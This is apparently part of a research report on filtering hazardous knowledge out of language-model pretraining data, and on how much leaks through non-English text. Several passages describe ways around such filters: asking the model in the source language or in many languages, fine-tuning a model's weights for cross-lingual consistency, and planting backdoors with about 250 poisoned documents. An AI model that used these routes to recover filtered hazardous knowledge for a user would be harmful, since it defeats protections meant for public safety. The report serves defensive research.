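The small model's t was 0.64% from Arabic to English, the direction that matters here. On the fitted line, a thousand appearances in English raise accuracy on English questions by about 49 percentage points, while a thousand in Arabic raise it by 0.3 points. The Arabic effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the top of its confidence interval corresponds to a t of about 7%.

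These estimates are limited because each comes from a single training run and a straight line fits the data imperfectly, since accuracy levels off as a fact appears more often. Gaber and colleagues also tried a curve, which fitted better and gave an even lower t (0.15% for the small English–Arabic model), but they trusted it less because its parameters could compensate for one another. A different bias may make the straight-line estimate too low. A quarter of the facts appeared a thousand times in the language of the question, where accuracy was already near its ceiling and the other language could add little. The other language could help more with facts that a filter has removed entirely from English, so their t could be somewhat higher.

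In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied how real facts transfer in the opposite direction, from English to Persian. They took a 572-million-parameter English model and continued its training on 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. They removed every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts from one version of that text. If the model trained on that version could correctly answer in Persian where Einstein died, it must have learned this from English. They tested each fact with one right answer and four similar wrong ones, so that the model couldn't succeed by matching a Persian name with an Iranian city.

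Without the Persian sentences about the test facts, the model chose the right Persian answer for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English. With the full Persian text it scored 59.7%, and the original English model, which had seen no Persian, scored 27.5%. Guessing would give 20%. Removing a similar amount of Persian text at random, while keeping the sentences about the test facts, did not lower the score, so the drop came from losing the facts and not from having less text.

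This result gives a rough estimate of t. Transfer from English closed 12.4 of the 32.2 points between no Persian training and the full Persian text, or 39% of the gap, even though the typical well-known subject appeared over five times as often in the English corpus (196,000 times) as in the Persian one (35,000). Since extra mentions bring diminishing returns, an English mention was probably worth at most about a tenth of a Persian one. This is a crude calculation from median frequencies, and the model saw most of the English text first and may have forgotten some of it, but the estimate is consistent with those from invented facts.

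Facts transferred much more often when their subject was common in the source language. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred at about the rate of the model that had seen no Persian, while those about subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions transferred at 46% to 51%. Facts about Persian historical figures and similar subjects, which are rare in English text, transferred at 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for facts about globally famous subjects. Much hazardous technical detail is closer in frequency to the rare subjects than to the famous ones, which is a reason to expect a low t.

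### Why facts stay in one language

The most common explanation for transfer is that a multilingual model develops internal representations that its languages share. If the French and English words for "water" produce similar activity inside the network, anything the model learns about water in one language should be usable in the other. Models do develop a good deal of shared structure, but they can't necessarily recall in one language a fact they learned in another.

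Gaber and colleagues tested whether facts transfer between languages with no shared vocabulary by training models on two copies of English. Both copies had the same text, split into tokens in the same way, but every token in the second copy had a different number, so to the model they were languages with no words in common. Facts learned in one copy didn't transfer to the other. The estimated t was −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one, both effectively zero. Differences in grammar, culture or writing quality can't explain this result, because the copies had none. Inside the model, the two vocabularies had similar structures that a simple mathematical transformation could largely line up, but the model had not connected matching words.

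The researchers then forced the two copies to share part of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in a model. Sharing 20% of each embedding raised the result only to 8.6%, but sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%. Starting the two copies with identical embeddings and letting them change during training gave 78.6%, because the embeddings of some matching tokens diverged. Real languages are never as separate as the two copies were, since web pages contain quotations, loanwords and translations. But the experiment shows that similarity between languages is not enough for a model to share facts between them.

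Names and symbols that look the same in several languages, like those that let an English blocklist catch some foreign-language papers, could help a model use in one language what it learned in another. Gaber and colleagues deliberately respelled their invented names in each script to remove this help, so their estimates of transfer may be too low for technical writing.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) reports a suggestive result from small models trained on synthetic facts in synthetic languages. One model answered questions about years perfectly across languages, but it could answer questions about cities only in the language in which it had learned the facts, where it also answered perfectly. If both languages wrote years with the same digits, those shared symbols could explain why only the facts about years transferred.

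Other results suggest that sharing tokens helps when the tokens mean the same thing in both languages, and that common spelling alone is not enough. Gaber and colleagues rewrote their Arabic text in Latin letters, which gave it many tokens in common with English, but t stayed at about zero. When they replaced each Arabic word with its English dictionary equivalent, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, t for the small model rose to 12.6%, and it was 17.9% in the Arabic-to-English direction. Doing the same to Russian gave an average of 23.3%. When they shuffled the dictionary so that the words no longer matched in meaning, t fell to 3.0%.

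Training on second-language text that merely names a subject may not help either. Oji and colleagues put their missing subjects back into the Persian text in neutral sentences that gave no information about them, and overall Persian accuracy fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. They suggest that the model may have learned a sparse, Persian-only representation of each subject, or that the repetitive sentences made it worse in general.

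If shared terms do raise t, then t and the filter's recall on other languages (r_N) are linked. An English blocklist is most likely to catch the non-English documents with the most English-looking terms, and the content of those documents should also transfer best. The documents it misses would then have a lower t than non-English technical text in general. No one has measured how strong this effect is.

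Parallel text, meaning documents together with their translations, helps models translate but appears to do little for other kinds of transfer between languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that translation depended heavily on bilingual documents, which made up less than 2% of the training data, while performance on other cross-lingual tasks hardly changed without them. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, varied the proportion of translated sentences in pretraining and found only a minimal effect on how well the model's internal representations matched across languages.

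*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger experiment with more mixed results. It trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English with either French or Swahili, placing each document next to its translation. This alone did not consistently improve language understanding. Following it with ordinary training on separate documents, within the same total budget, raised the English–French translation score from 19.25 to 34.03 BLEU but left understanding almost unchanged, at 47.79% against 47.74%. None of these three studies tested whether a fact stated only in one language became available in another, but they suggest that translated documents can give a model good translation skills without merging what it learned in the two languages.

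Finally, a model may have stored a fact but fail to retrieve it when the question is in another language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) prompted models to draw on several languages while answering. On ECLeKTic, this improved the transfer of knowledge in every model tested and brought out facts that ordinary questions had missed. So at least some of the knowledge that seems to be missing when a model is questioned in English is present but hard to retrieve. An ordinary test would score the model about the same either way, but someone trying to extract the information might still get it if the model has stored it.

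### Why scaling laws give a different answer

The largest study of transfer between languages measures something else. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their measure was loss, the error a model makes in predicting the next token. The law they fitted treats text in other languages as a discounted addition to text in the target language:

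effective data = D_target + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + … + τ_other D_other.

D is the number of tokens in each language, adjusted for repeated text, and each τ is the weight of a token from another language. The τ weights are defined much like t, but for loss instead of facts.

Longpre and colleagues also estimated a transfer score for 1,444 pairs of languages by comparing 2-billion-parameter models trained half on language A and half on language B with models trained on B alone. The score is zero if the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens to predict B equally well, so the text in A neither helped nor hurt. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. A score of s corresponds to a t of s/(2 − s), which gives about −0.10 and −0.16. These conversions are approximate because the published scores are normalized, but on average the text in A slightly hurt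 the model's ability to predict B.

The negative scores probably arise because a model of fixed size has to divide its capacity between languages. But if the model can grow, the fitted law predicts that a developer who quadruples the number of languages needs a model 1.4 times as large and 32% less text in each language. For a move from one language to four, this means each foreign token is worth about 15% of a native one. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which studied models of up to 1.46 billion parameters, also found that the total transfer from other languages predicted a model's loss in English, French, German and Korean.

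Training on a second language can lower a model's loss without transferring facts, because most of the loss on ordinary text comes from grammar, style and common words. Gaber and colleagues' bilingual English–Arabic models predicted text slightly better than models trained on either half of the data alone, even though hardly any facts had transferred. Loss-based scaling laws therefore can't provide a value of t for technical knowledge, but they give some idea of which languages help each other.

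Longpre and colleagues found that languages helped each other more when they shared a script or a language family, and that script mattered more. Pairs that share both, such as Spanish and French, tended to help each other about equally. For other pairs, how much A helped B was a poor predictor of how much B helped A. English was one of the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, but it seemed to gain less from other languages than they gained from it. If the same is true of facts, results from English into Persian would overstate t from Persian into English, which is the direction that matters for leakage.

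### A range for t

No controlled study seems to have measured how well a model can use in English the facts it learned in another language with the same script, such as German, Spanish or Portuguese. The estimates in the table combine the controlled results with a judgement about how far those results generalise.

| Content and language | Likely t into English |
|---|---|
| Facts from a different script, with few shared names | 0 to 0.1 |
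| Facts from a related language, or with many shared names and formulas | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| General reasoning skills | close to 1, but English text already teaches them |

The first row comes almost directly from the experiments with invented facts. The second is an inference from the word-for-word dictionary experiments, where t was 13% to 23%. A German technical page shares far fewer words with English than dictionary-translated Arabic does, but its grammar is closer and its technical names need no translation, so t for German could be higher or lower than in those experiments.

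For leaked technical text in a mixture of languages, a reasonable central estimate of t is 0.1, with a range of 0.01 to 0.3. The upper end also leaves some room for large models to do better than small ones, though it is unclear whether they do. In the English–Arabic experiments, t rose from 0.9% to 5.9% with a model about 20 times as large, but it did not rise between the two copies of English, and ECLeKTic found little improvement in transfer with size. The largest model in the controlled experiments had 7 billion parameters, and developers now train far larger ones.

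Oji and colleagues' results suggest, however, that a rare fact may hardly transfer at all, partly because the model never learned it well in the source language. A single obscure Russian document would then add less to what the model knows in English than an average value of t implies, while material on a subject that many Russian textbooks cover could add more.

### Asking in the language of the source

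Everything so far assumes that the question is in English, but someone who wants the information can also ask in Russian. If the model learned a fact from Russian text, answering a question in Russian needs no transfer between languages, so t is close to 1 for that user.

This takes very little effort. A user who knows no Russian can translate the question and the answer with a free translation program or the model itself. Models that have the knowledge barrier can also translate, according to the 2024 work on the barrier. The user doesn't need to know which language the source was in, because a short program can ask the same question in twenty languages and translate the answers back. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* used a more refined version of this idea, which also improved recall of facts that were in the model's training data in the language of the question.

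A low t therefore mainly protects against people who ask only in English, which probably includes many casual users. It does little to stop someone determined enough to look for hazardous information in a model.

Even so, the separation between languages limits what such a person can get. Suppose ten leaked documents on a subject remain in each of ten languages, including Russian but not English, and t between any two languages is 0.1. A question in Russian draws on the ten Russian documents in full and on a tenth of the other ninety, the equivalent of 19 documents. A question in English draws on a tenth of all hundred, the equivalent of 10. Without the separation, both questions would draw on all hundred in full. The user can still ask in each language and combine the answers, but has to work out how they fit together and which are wrong.

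A model also has to be competent in a language before anyone can use what it learned in that language. If a corpus contains only accidental foreign text, the model may learn too little Chinese to understand a technical question or write a coherent answer. GPT-2 could translate some French after training on the little French text in its corpus, but its French would not have been good enough for a consultation on chemistry. A developer who deliberately adds 5% multilingual text to a corpus of trillions of tokens gives the model enough text to become fluent in several major languages. This lets more hazardous foreign text into the corpus and also makes what the model learns from it easier to use.

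An attacker who has the model's weights could presumably also train it to answer consistently across languages on harmless facts, such as capital cities, and hope that the improvement extends to hazardous ones. Gaber and colleagues list several methods that aim for this consistency, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and describe them as restoring access to knowledge the model already holds. There seems to be no published attempt at this attack on a filtered model. If it worked, the attacker could raise t without any hazardous text, which is the hardest part to supply in the fine-tuning attacks on *Deep Ignorance*.

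The language of the question matters less when the relevant text is in the prompt. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of Wikipedia articles, one in English and the other in one of five languages. Only the non-English article contained the answer. The commercial models they classed as closed-source did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the other language. Three open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 percentage points better when the question was in the language of the article containing the answer. When the researchers altered the English article to contradict the other one, models tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question. Because t describes stored knowledge, a low t gives little protection when a user can find the foreign document and paste it into the prompt.

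### What an English test can miss

If t is about 0.1, an English test detects leaked non-English text poorly. Suppose leaked Russian text raised a model's score on Russian biology questions by 8 points, about as much as the effect of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. If the gain were proportional to the amount of text, the English score would rise by only 0.8 points, well within the sampling error of 1.7 points on the robust version of WMDP-Bio. The developer would conclude that the filter had worked, but anyone who asked in Russian would get most of the benefit of the English text it removed.

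Unlearning research has run into a similar problem. In *Learn and Unlearn* (2024), researchers planted false information in models through training data in various languages, then tried to remove it. Unlearning in English eliminated about 90% of the harmful outputs for questions in English, but much more persisted in other languages. The researchers warned that testing only in English gives "a false sense of security".

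*Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) measured how much knowledge survived in other languages once a model could no longer produce it in a chosen base language. Its persistence score is 0 when nothing survives. With English as the base, the score was 0.05 in languages that the unlearning had not covered and between 0.07 and 0.17 in the other languages that it had covered. With Hebrew or Tamil as the base, it reached 0.44. English was the most reliable single check of the eight languages, but checking only English would still miss some surviving knowledge.

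Testing a model in English is probably a less reliable check on filtering than on unlearning. Unlearning often starts with knowledge that the model can express in many languages and suppresses it to some degree in all of them. If a filter works well only in English, the remaining knowledge comes mostly from text in other languages, and the model may never have been able to express it in English.

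The obvious remedy is to translate the WMDP-Bio questions into the five or ten languages with the most technical text in the corpus. The question set is small, so this would cost little compared with training a model. The translations need care, because machine translation can introduce errors and unnatural phrasing. Oji and colleagues had a native speaker write their Persian test sentences for this reason.

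A low score on the translated questions could still mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that its Russian is too weak to understand the questions. A developer can tell these apart by adding harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same language, for example on general biology. If the model does well on general biology in Russian but scores at chance on the proxy questions, the filter has probably worked in Russian. If it scores at chance on both, the test hasn't shown that the knowledge is missing. The developer should also run the same questions on a model trained without the filter, as O'Brien and colleagues did in English, because the difference between the two models' scores shows how much the filter removed in that language.

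## How much capability comes back when a little hazardous text slips through?

The harm from hazardous text that slips through a filter depends on how capability rises with the amount of text on a subject. Removing 99% of that text doesn't necessarily remove 99% of the capability. If a hundred papers describe the same technique, a model trained on ten of them may already have learned most of what the other ninety contain. But a model may not learn a fact that appears only once in trillions of training tokens.

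### Three possible shapes

Suppose each fact in a subject appears 1,000 times in the unfiltered corpus, and that this is enough for the model to learn the subject fully. A filter then removes most of the text, leaving a random sample. The table shows how much of the knowledge comes back under three assumptions.

| Text missed | Appearances left per fact | Proportional | Steep at first | Threshold of 50 appearances |
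|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 10 | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| 10% | 100 | 10% | 67% | 100% |

The "steep at first" column uses the formula log(1 + n) / log(1 + 1,000), where n is the number of appearances left. Once n is fairly large, each doubling adds about the same amount of knowledge, so early appearances add the most. In the last column, the model learns nothing about a fact it has seen fewer than 50 times and learns it completely at 50 or more. These numbers are invented, but they show that a 1% residue could restore a third of the capability or none of it, depending on the shape of the learning curve.

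### How many appearances a fact needs

It is hard to say how many times a model must see a fact to learn it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that there may be no clear yes-or-no definition of "learned", so it measures how the rate of correct recall changes with the number of times the model has seen the fact.

Gaber and colleagues also got a dose-response curve from the invented facts they used to measure transfer efficiency (t). They first tested the facts on models trained in a single language. Accuracy was around chance for facts that never appeared and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances, so early appearances added more than later ones. This is close to the steep shape. However, the team wrote every text to convey the fact, while a real document may mention it only in passing.

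*Physics of Language Models* (2024) also used 1,000 exposures per fact, on invented biographies, and found that models then stored about 2 bits of information per parameter. It distinguishes exposures from passes over the data, since a single pass through a web crawl might show a model the capital of the United States a million times.

Frequency also matters in studies of real text. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models answer a factual question better when more training documents relate to it, and worse when researchers remove those documents before training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found that this link appears early in training, because models learn the most common facts first.

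The survey also reports that models make few inferences from their training text. A model given the sentence "a robin is a bird" in its prompt can infer that robins can fly, but training on that sentence doesn't make the model more likely to predict that robins can fly. If the same is true of today's much larger models, a model trained on a leaked document would learn mostly what the document states explicitly.

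The best evidence for a threshold comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies of invented people, with five facts about each, and mixed them with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training data. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share passed 30%. More training barely helped, and at a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times. They found the same pattern with a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

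Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall error most by storing the most frequent patterns, and storing a rare fact in their place would reduce it less. Their theory predicts that the threshold falls as a power of model size, and their results on the biographies and on facts from Wikipedia matched this prediction.

The thresholds don't carry over to large models. At a share of 30%, each invented person accounts for about one token in a million. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 14 million tokens for five facts, and large models learn facts that are much rarer than that. Gaber and colleagues' experiment, with only 2,048 facts to store, is probably closer to a large model learning a narrow hazardous subject. But neither study tested facts that appear only a few times, as most technical details would if 1% of the hazardous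 text remained.

### Filtering medicine out of a corpus

Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured what a model still learns about a whole subject after filtering. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless proxy, while keeping biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using either a document filter or a token filter. The most thorough version of the token filter, called removal, replaces each medical token with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the document.

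One study measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown, which is the computation spent on the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal.

These figures are easier to interpret as model sizes. The researchers increased model size and training data together, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token removal, the 7,000-fold slowdown makes it equivalent to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main comparison, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to be extrapolated from the trend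 line.

Models trained with either filter scored near chance on two medical exams, and their written answers were often nonsense. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained on filtered documents gave a temperature below 40°F as a sign of a cold and one below 70°F as a sign of Covid.

The document filter probably did worse because medical text is scattered through documents about other things. About 77% of documents contained some medical tokens, according to the researchers' token classifier, but the document filter flagged only 18%, so at least 59% of documents stayed in the corpus with some medical text in them. These fragments presumably explain much of the gap between 30 and 7,000, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

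The fragments left by document filtering also seem to have made the model easier to tamper with. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed nearly nine times as much text as the one trained with document filtering. Most of that difference would not show up on an exam where both models score near chance.

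The researchers then tested how much classifier errors matter by flipping a random share of the labels from their best token classifier, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones came out. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when there were few to begin with, but made little difference when there were already many. This is what one would expect if capability rises steeply with the first text that gets through.

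Before any labels were flipped, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping 5% of its labels raises the error rate to about 15%. Nobody has used this method to test what happens when a filter goes from missing nothing to missing 1%. The flips also removed harmless text, but this probably explains little of the filter's loss of effectiveness, which was measured on medical text.

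Rathi and Radford suggest that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets a very aggressive threshold. Such a filter removes nearly all of the unwanted text along with a good deal of harmless text, and a large enough model can learn what it needs from the rest. In their tests, more aggressive filtering gave a better trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as the models grew, though it made models of any given size perform worse on everything. They ran these tests with their best classifier at different thresholds, so how well the approach works with a poor classifier is partly an inference.

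The approach also requires the classifier to score hazardous text at least slightly higher than harmless text. An English classifier may not do this for Turkish, so a developer who lowers the threshold could lose a large amount of harmless Turkish text before removing most of the hazardous text.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, started from the assumption that some unwanted text will always get past the classifier. Their method, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), is a version of an earlier technique called gradient routing, which confines unwanted knowledge to one part of the network so that the developer can delete it. It works as follows:

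1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In the main test this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as unwanted, only the reserved part changes.
3. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the developer switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
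4. Unlabelled text, including any unwanted text that the classifier missed, can change the whole network.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The method tolerates missed text because the reserved part of the network has already become the part that handles the unwanted subject. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved part.

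They tested SGTM on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using each story in both English and Spanish translation. They aimed to train a 64-million-parameter model that learned English but not Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled to simulate text that a classifier had missed, and compared SGTM with ordinary filtering, which drops the labelled Spanish and trains on everything else.

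Filtering lost much of its effect when it missed only 1% of the Spanish stories, or about 7 million tokens. The filtered model then predicted Spanish noticeably better than a model trained with a perfect filter, while the SGTM model nearly matched the perfectly filtered one. The SGTM model learned English less efficiently, finishing about where the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

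Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by comparing SGTM with ordinary models trained on all the English text and varying amounts of Spanish. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the SGTM model had the same error on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives SGTM's leakage ratio, about 0.7%. For filtering the ratio is 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns from missed text in the ordinary way. A filter that missed only 1% of the Spanish would therefore let through over seven times as much Spanish as SGTM effectively did when the labels missed 20%.

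In this experiment, Spanish itself was the knowledge to be removed, so the result doesn't show whether Spanish text can restore hazardous facts that a developer has removed in English. Almost any Spanish sentence teaches some of the same common words and grammar, so a model can learn a lot from a small sample, as GPT-2 did with French. But a model needs separate examples of each technical fact, so the steep loss of protection in this test is probably close to the worst case for a technical subject.

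SGTM might also work less well on missed foreign text than these results suggest. The unlabelled Spanish stories were just like the labelled ones. If a developer labelled hazardous text only in English, the model would have no labelled Russian examples to direct Russian virology into the reserved part. Since models often fail to connect facts across languages, the Russian text might mostly change the rest of the network. Nobody seems to have tested this.

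In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of the English Wikipedia text used to train a 254-million-parameter model. This experiment is closer to hazard filtering than the first, and its errors arose naturally. For example, some articles filed under other subjects contained biology. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. An unfiltered model would have needed 5% of the computation to match the weakly filtered model on biology, and 4% to match the strictly filtered one. These 20-fold and 25-fold slowdowns are fairly close to the 30-fold slowdown Rathi and Radford found for document filtering.

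The strict filter also added little resistance to tampering. Restoring performance on biology to the unfiltered level took 85 million tokens of biology text with the weak filter and 92 million with the strict one. It took 13 million for an unfiltered model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. So the biology left in neighbouring subjects made little difference to how much text an attacker would need to restore the rest. This is more reassuring than the medical result, although the models were small and the team measured only how well the models predicted text.

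### Why 250 documents can be enough

One alarming result about small amounts of text comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, aiming to make the models write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

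The backdoor attack worked with 250 planted documents at every model size, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this didn't dilute the effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In another test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

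Implanting a trigger is much easier than teaching a science. All 250 documents teach the same association between one phrase and one response, and the attacker designs every document to teach it. Nothing else in the corpus contains the phrase, so no other text weakens the association. A technical subject consists of thousands of facts and procedures. If 250 leaked documents covered such a subject, most of its details would appear only a few times, and some not at all. Those documents would also have been written for readers who already knew the basics.

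The poisoning result does suggest that adding harmless text won't protect a model from a small amount of hazardous text. A filter with the same recall would then protect less as the corpus grows. With 10,000 hazardous documents in a corpus, a filter with 98% recall misses 200. If the corpus grows tenfold and the hazardous text grows with it, the same filter misses 2,000, and the developer would need 99.8% recall to get back to 200. Shilov and colleagues similarly infer from it that larger models need more accurate classifiers for the same protection.

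Two findings from the poisoning experiments favour the defender. Training on clean text afterwards slowly weakened the effect, and the attack needed more documents when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of texts that the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments. However, developers normally shuffle their data, which would spread leaked foreign-language documents through training and make them more effective than if they were clustered.

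### Scattered errors and whole blocks

In the label-flipping and TinyStories experiments, the missed text was a random sample of the unwanted text, but an English filter's errors on other languages are systematic. It may catch nearly every English paper on a topic and miss nearly every Russian one, so the missed Russian text could cover the whole topic.

Suppose the subject in the earlier example has 100 topics of equal size, and two filters each miss 1% of its tokens. The first filter misses a random 1%, which leaves 10 appearances of every fact. The second misses only the text on one topic, which is all in Russian. The facts in that topic keep all 1,000 appearances, and no text on the other 99 topics remains. In the last column, t is 0.1, so 1,000 Russian appearances are worth about 100 English ones.

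| Shape | Scattered: knowledge of every topic | Block: the missed topic, asked in Russian | Block: the missed topic, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Steep at first | 35% | 100% | 67% |
| Threshold of 50 appearances | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A block of missed text confined to one of the 100 topics never restores more than 1% of the knowledge averaged over all topics, though it always restores more of that one topic than scattered errors do. If the curve is steep, so that a little text restores much of the knowledge, scattered errors raise the average far more than the block does, and the experiments above would exaggerate the harm from foreign text.

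How much a model knows about a single topic may matter more than its average across topics, because a difficult technical task usually requires many facts together. If a procedure needs ten facts and the model has a 35% chance of knowing each, independently of the others, it knows all ten about once in 36,000 cases. A model trained on the complete Russian text might know them all. The difference is even greater for rare facts. If a fact appears 20 times in the unfiltered corpus and a random 1% of the text slips through the filter, there is an 82% chance that none of those appearances remain. If the text that slips through is instead an intact block containing the fact, all 20 remain.

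Gu and colleagues found that when they randomly dropped some people from a set of biographies but kept the total amount of biographical text the same, the model saw the remaining people more often and memorized more biographies in total. This concentration helped the model learn, so below the threshold, a block of missed text is worse than scattered errors even on average.

Real foreign text is unlikely to be as concentrated as in this example, because scientists in most countries work on much the same topics as those writing in English. If 1% of the text on every topic is foreign and the filter misses all of it, each fact keeps about 10 appearances, just as with scattered errors. Those 10 may also be split among languages between which the model transfers little knowledge, in which case it would learn less than it would from scattered errors. The filter is likely to miss a complete block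 only where one country's researchers wrote much of the literature on a topic, or where local-language textbooks and manuals cover it well.

Whole documents probably teach more than fragments. Most of the medical text that escaped Rathi and Radford's document filter was fragments in documents mainly about something else, whereas the foreign-language documents that an English blocklist is most likely to miss include lecture notes and manuals, which explain a subject in order and connect its parts.

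A test of the whole subject could easily miss the recovery of knowledge about a single topic. If one topic in a hundred came back completely, it would affect about 9 of the 868 questions in the robust version of WMDP-Bio. Raising accuracy on those 9 from 25% to 75% would add half a percentage point to the total score, well below the sampling error of 1.7 points. This would be true even if the questions were in the same language as the leaked text. To detect the change, a developer would have to score each topic separately, with many more questions on each.

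### Larger models and the same residue

The models in these filtering experiments had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and larger models generally learn more from the same text. Gu and colleagues found that larger models could learn a set of facts when it made up a smaller share of the training data. If models can store 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, and a million technical facts of 50 bits each would take up less than 0.4% of that. The rest of a huge corpus also takes up space, but lack of room is unlikely to stop a large model from learning a narrow subject.

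Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from filtering, measured against unfiltered models, grew with model size. Their filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Someone trying to misuse a model cares about how much it knows, and a large filtered model could know more about a hazardous subject than a small unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering might become less effective again at larger sizes, if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

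For current models, the evidence supports only a wide range of estimates. If a scattered 1% of the hazardous text gets through the filter, it could restore anywhere from almost nothing to about a third of the capability that a perfect filter would remove, and 10% is a reasonable middle guess. The upper end applies to facts that appear hundreds of times in the unfiltered corpus, and rare details should be near the bottom. If the missed foreign text covers a topic completely, it is safer to assume that the model learns most of the topic in that language, and that t determines how much the model can use in English.

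## Does non-English leakage materially weaken filtering in an English-dominated corpus?

In a mostly English corpus, hazardous text that a filter misses in other languages probably adds little to what the model can do in English. A short calculation shows why, and when this would no longer be true.

Take all the hazardous text in the corpus before filtering as one unit. The English part that gets past the filter is

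E = (1 − s)(1 − r_E),

which is the English share of the hazardous text multiplied by the fraction of it that the filter misses. The non-English part is

N = t · s · (1 − r_N).

Here s(1 − r_N) is the amount of non-English text that gets past the filter, and t converts it into the amount of English text that would add as much to the model's capability in English. If t is 0.3, ten leaked Russian tokens count as three English ones.

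### A worked case

Suppose that 2% of the hazardous text is not in English (s = 0.02), the filter catches 98% of the English text (r_E = 0.98) and none of the rest (r_N = 0), and t is 0.3. These values only illustrate the method. They give

E = 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 and N = 0.3 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.006.

The other languages therefore increase the hazardous text left after filtering by about 31%. Yet the share of hazardous text that the filter removes, counted in English equivalents, falls only from 98.0% to 97.4%. The percentage increase is large because the filter leaves so little English hazardous text.

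The same leak matters less when the English filter is worse. If r_E is 0.80, E rises to 0.196 while N stays at 0.006, so the other languages enlarge the residue by only about 3%.

Setting N equal to E gives the break-even share, the value of s at which leaked foreign text adds as much as leaked English text:

s* = (1 − r_E) / [(1 − r_E) + t(1 − r_N)].

In the worked case, this share is 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%. With r_E at 0.80 it is 0.20/0.50, or 40%, far more foreign text than an English-dominated corpus is likely to contain. Other languages therefore matter more as the English filter improves. If a developer raised r_E from 98% to 99.8%, the English residue would shrink tenfold, but the combined residue would fall only from 0.0256 to about 0.008. Three quarters of that remainder would come from other languages.

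### More realistic values

For a corpus with about 5% multilingual text, the central estimates are 1% for s, 40% for an English blocklist's r_N, and 0.1 for t. The table varies these three and keeps r_E at 98%, the recall O'Brien and colleagues measured for their blocklist.

| Corpus | s | r_N | t | E | N | Residue enlarged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to be purely English | 0.1% | 40% | 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.00006 | 0.3% |
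| About 5% multilingual, central estimates | 1% | 40% | 0.1 | 0.0198 | 0.0006 | 3% |
| About 5% multilingual, pessimistic estimates | 5% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.0190 | 0.0135 | 71% |
| Large science collection, a tenth of it non-English | 10% | 40% | 0.1 | 0.0180 | 0.0060 | 33% |

The pessimistic row combines the unfavourable ends of all three ranges, and that combination is unlikely. The scenario in the last row is a more realistic worry, because developers rarely report which languages their scientific text is in.

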